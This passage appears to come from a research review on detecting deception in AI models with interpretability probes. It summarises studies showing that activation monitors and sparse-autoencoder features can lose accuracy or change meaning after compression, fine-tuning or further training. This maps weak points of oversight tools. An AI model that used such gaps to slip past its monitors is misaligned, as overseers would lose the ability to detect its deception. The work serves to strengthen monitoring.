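Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception in advanced AI. Current tools explain only part of a model's activity, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it in the rest. He doesn't think black-box methods are reliable either, and recommends using several imperfect methods together.

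How much a probe adds to a behavioural test depends on whether the two miss the same models. If each misses 20% of deceptive models, together they miss only 4% when their failures are independent, but still 20% when they miss the same models. A probe developed on examples caught by the behavioural test may miss nearly the same models as the test.

### Probes after further training

Even a reliable probe may not stay reliable when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, kept the probes fixed and tested them after 12 kinds of update. The probes looked for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Some updates compressed the weights to save memory. Others fine-tuned the model, either by adding a small set of new weights or by also merging them into the originals.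 The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update:

| Update | Cases | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression only | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, new weights kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning, new weights merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning of a compressed model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

A failed probe could mean that the information had disappeared or that it had moved to a different direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models. They recovered most of the lost accuracy, so in most cases the information was still there. Duan then repaired the old probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no labelled examples. This restored all 111 failed cases that he selected for repair.

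Tsatsos found much less damage, even though the changes to the models were larger. He built probes for harmful requests on four base models, which were trained only to continue text, and applied them to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger reasoning model. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the original set of prompts changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

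Both results are possible partly because a change in direction can noticeably harm a weak probe but have little effect on one with a wide margin. Suppose the direction turns by 30 degrees towards one along which prompts hardly vary. The old probe then measures only cos 30°, or 0.87, of the distance between the two groups. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.993 falls to about 0.983, while one of 0.848 falls to 0.813.

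In Duan's study, the median starting score was 0.993 for the refusal probes and 0.848 for the personal-information probes. The refusal probes, trained on the same prompts that Tsatsos used, had large drops in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the personal-information probes. But the median drop for personal information was 0.089, far more than a 30-degree rotation would cause, so rotation can't be the whole explanation.

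A wide margin does not guarantee safety either. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes trained on that set of prompts lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUROC after a small model received extra training in refusing requests. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Undoing a rotation recovered about half of the loss, and recovering the rest required stretching the activations as well. The paper also describes models in which realignment can't help, because the information was gone and even newly trained probes failed.

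Features from sparse autoencoders have a similar record. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and co-authors in which a dictionary learned from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary made for the chat version. On another model, the base dictionary worked poorly. Galichin and co-authors found that features from base models were still relevant in chat models but became active in different patterns. A researcher's label for a feature in the base model may therefore be misleading in the chat model, even if the dictionary still reproduces the activations well.

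A probe can also keep both its direction and its accuracy while the effect of that direction changes. Heidari and colleagues studied published versions of the Olmo models from several stages of training. The "real use" direction turned by 34 to 44 degrees when the base models first learned from example conversations. After that, the direction hardly moved and the probe's accuracy was stable. But pushing the activations along the direction had a larger effect on the models' output at each successive stage, and the effect became concentrated in fewer layers. Rechecking only the probe's accuracy would have missed this change, so researchers also need to repeat the intervention after further training.
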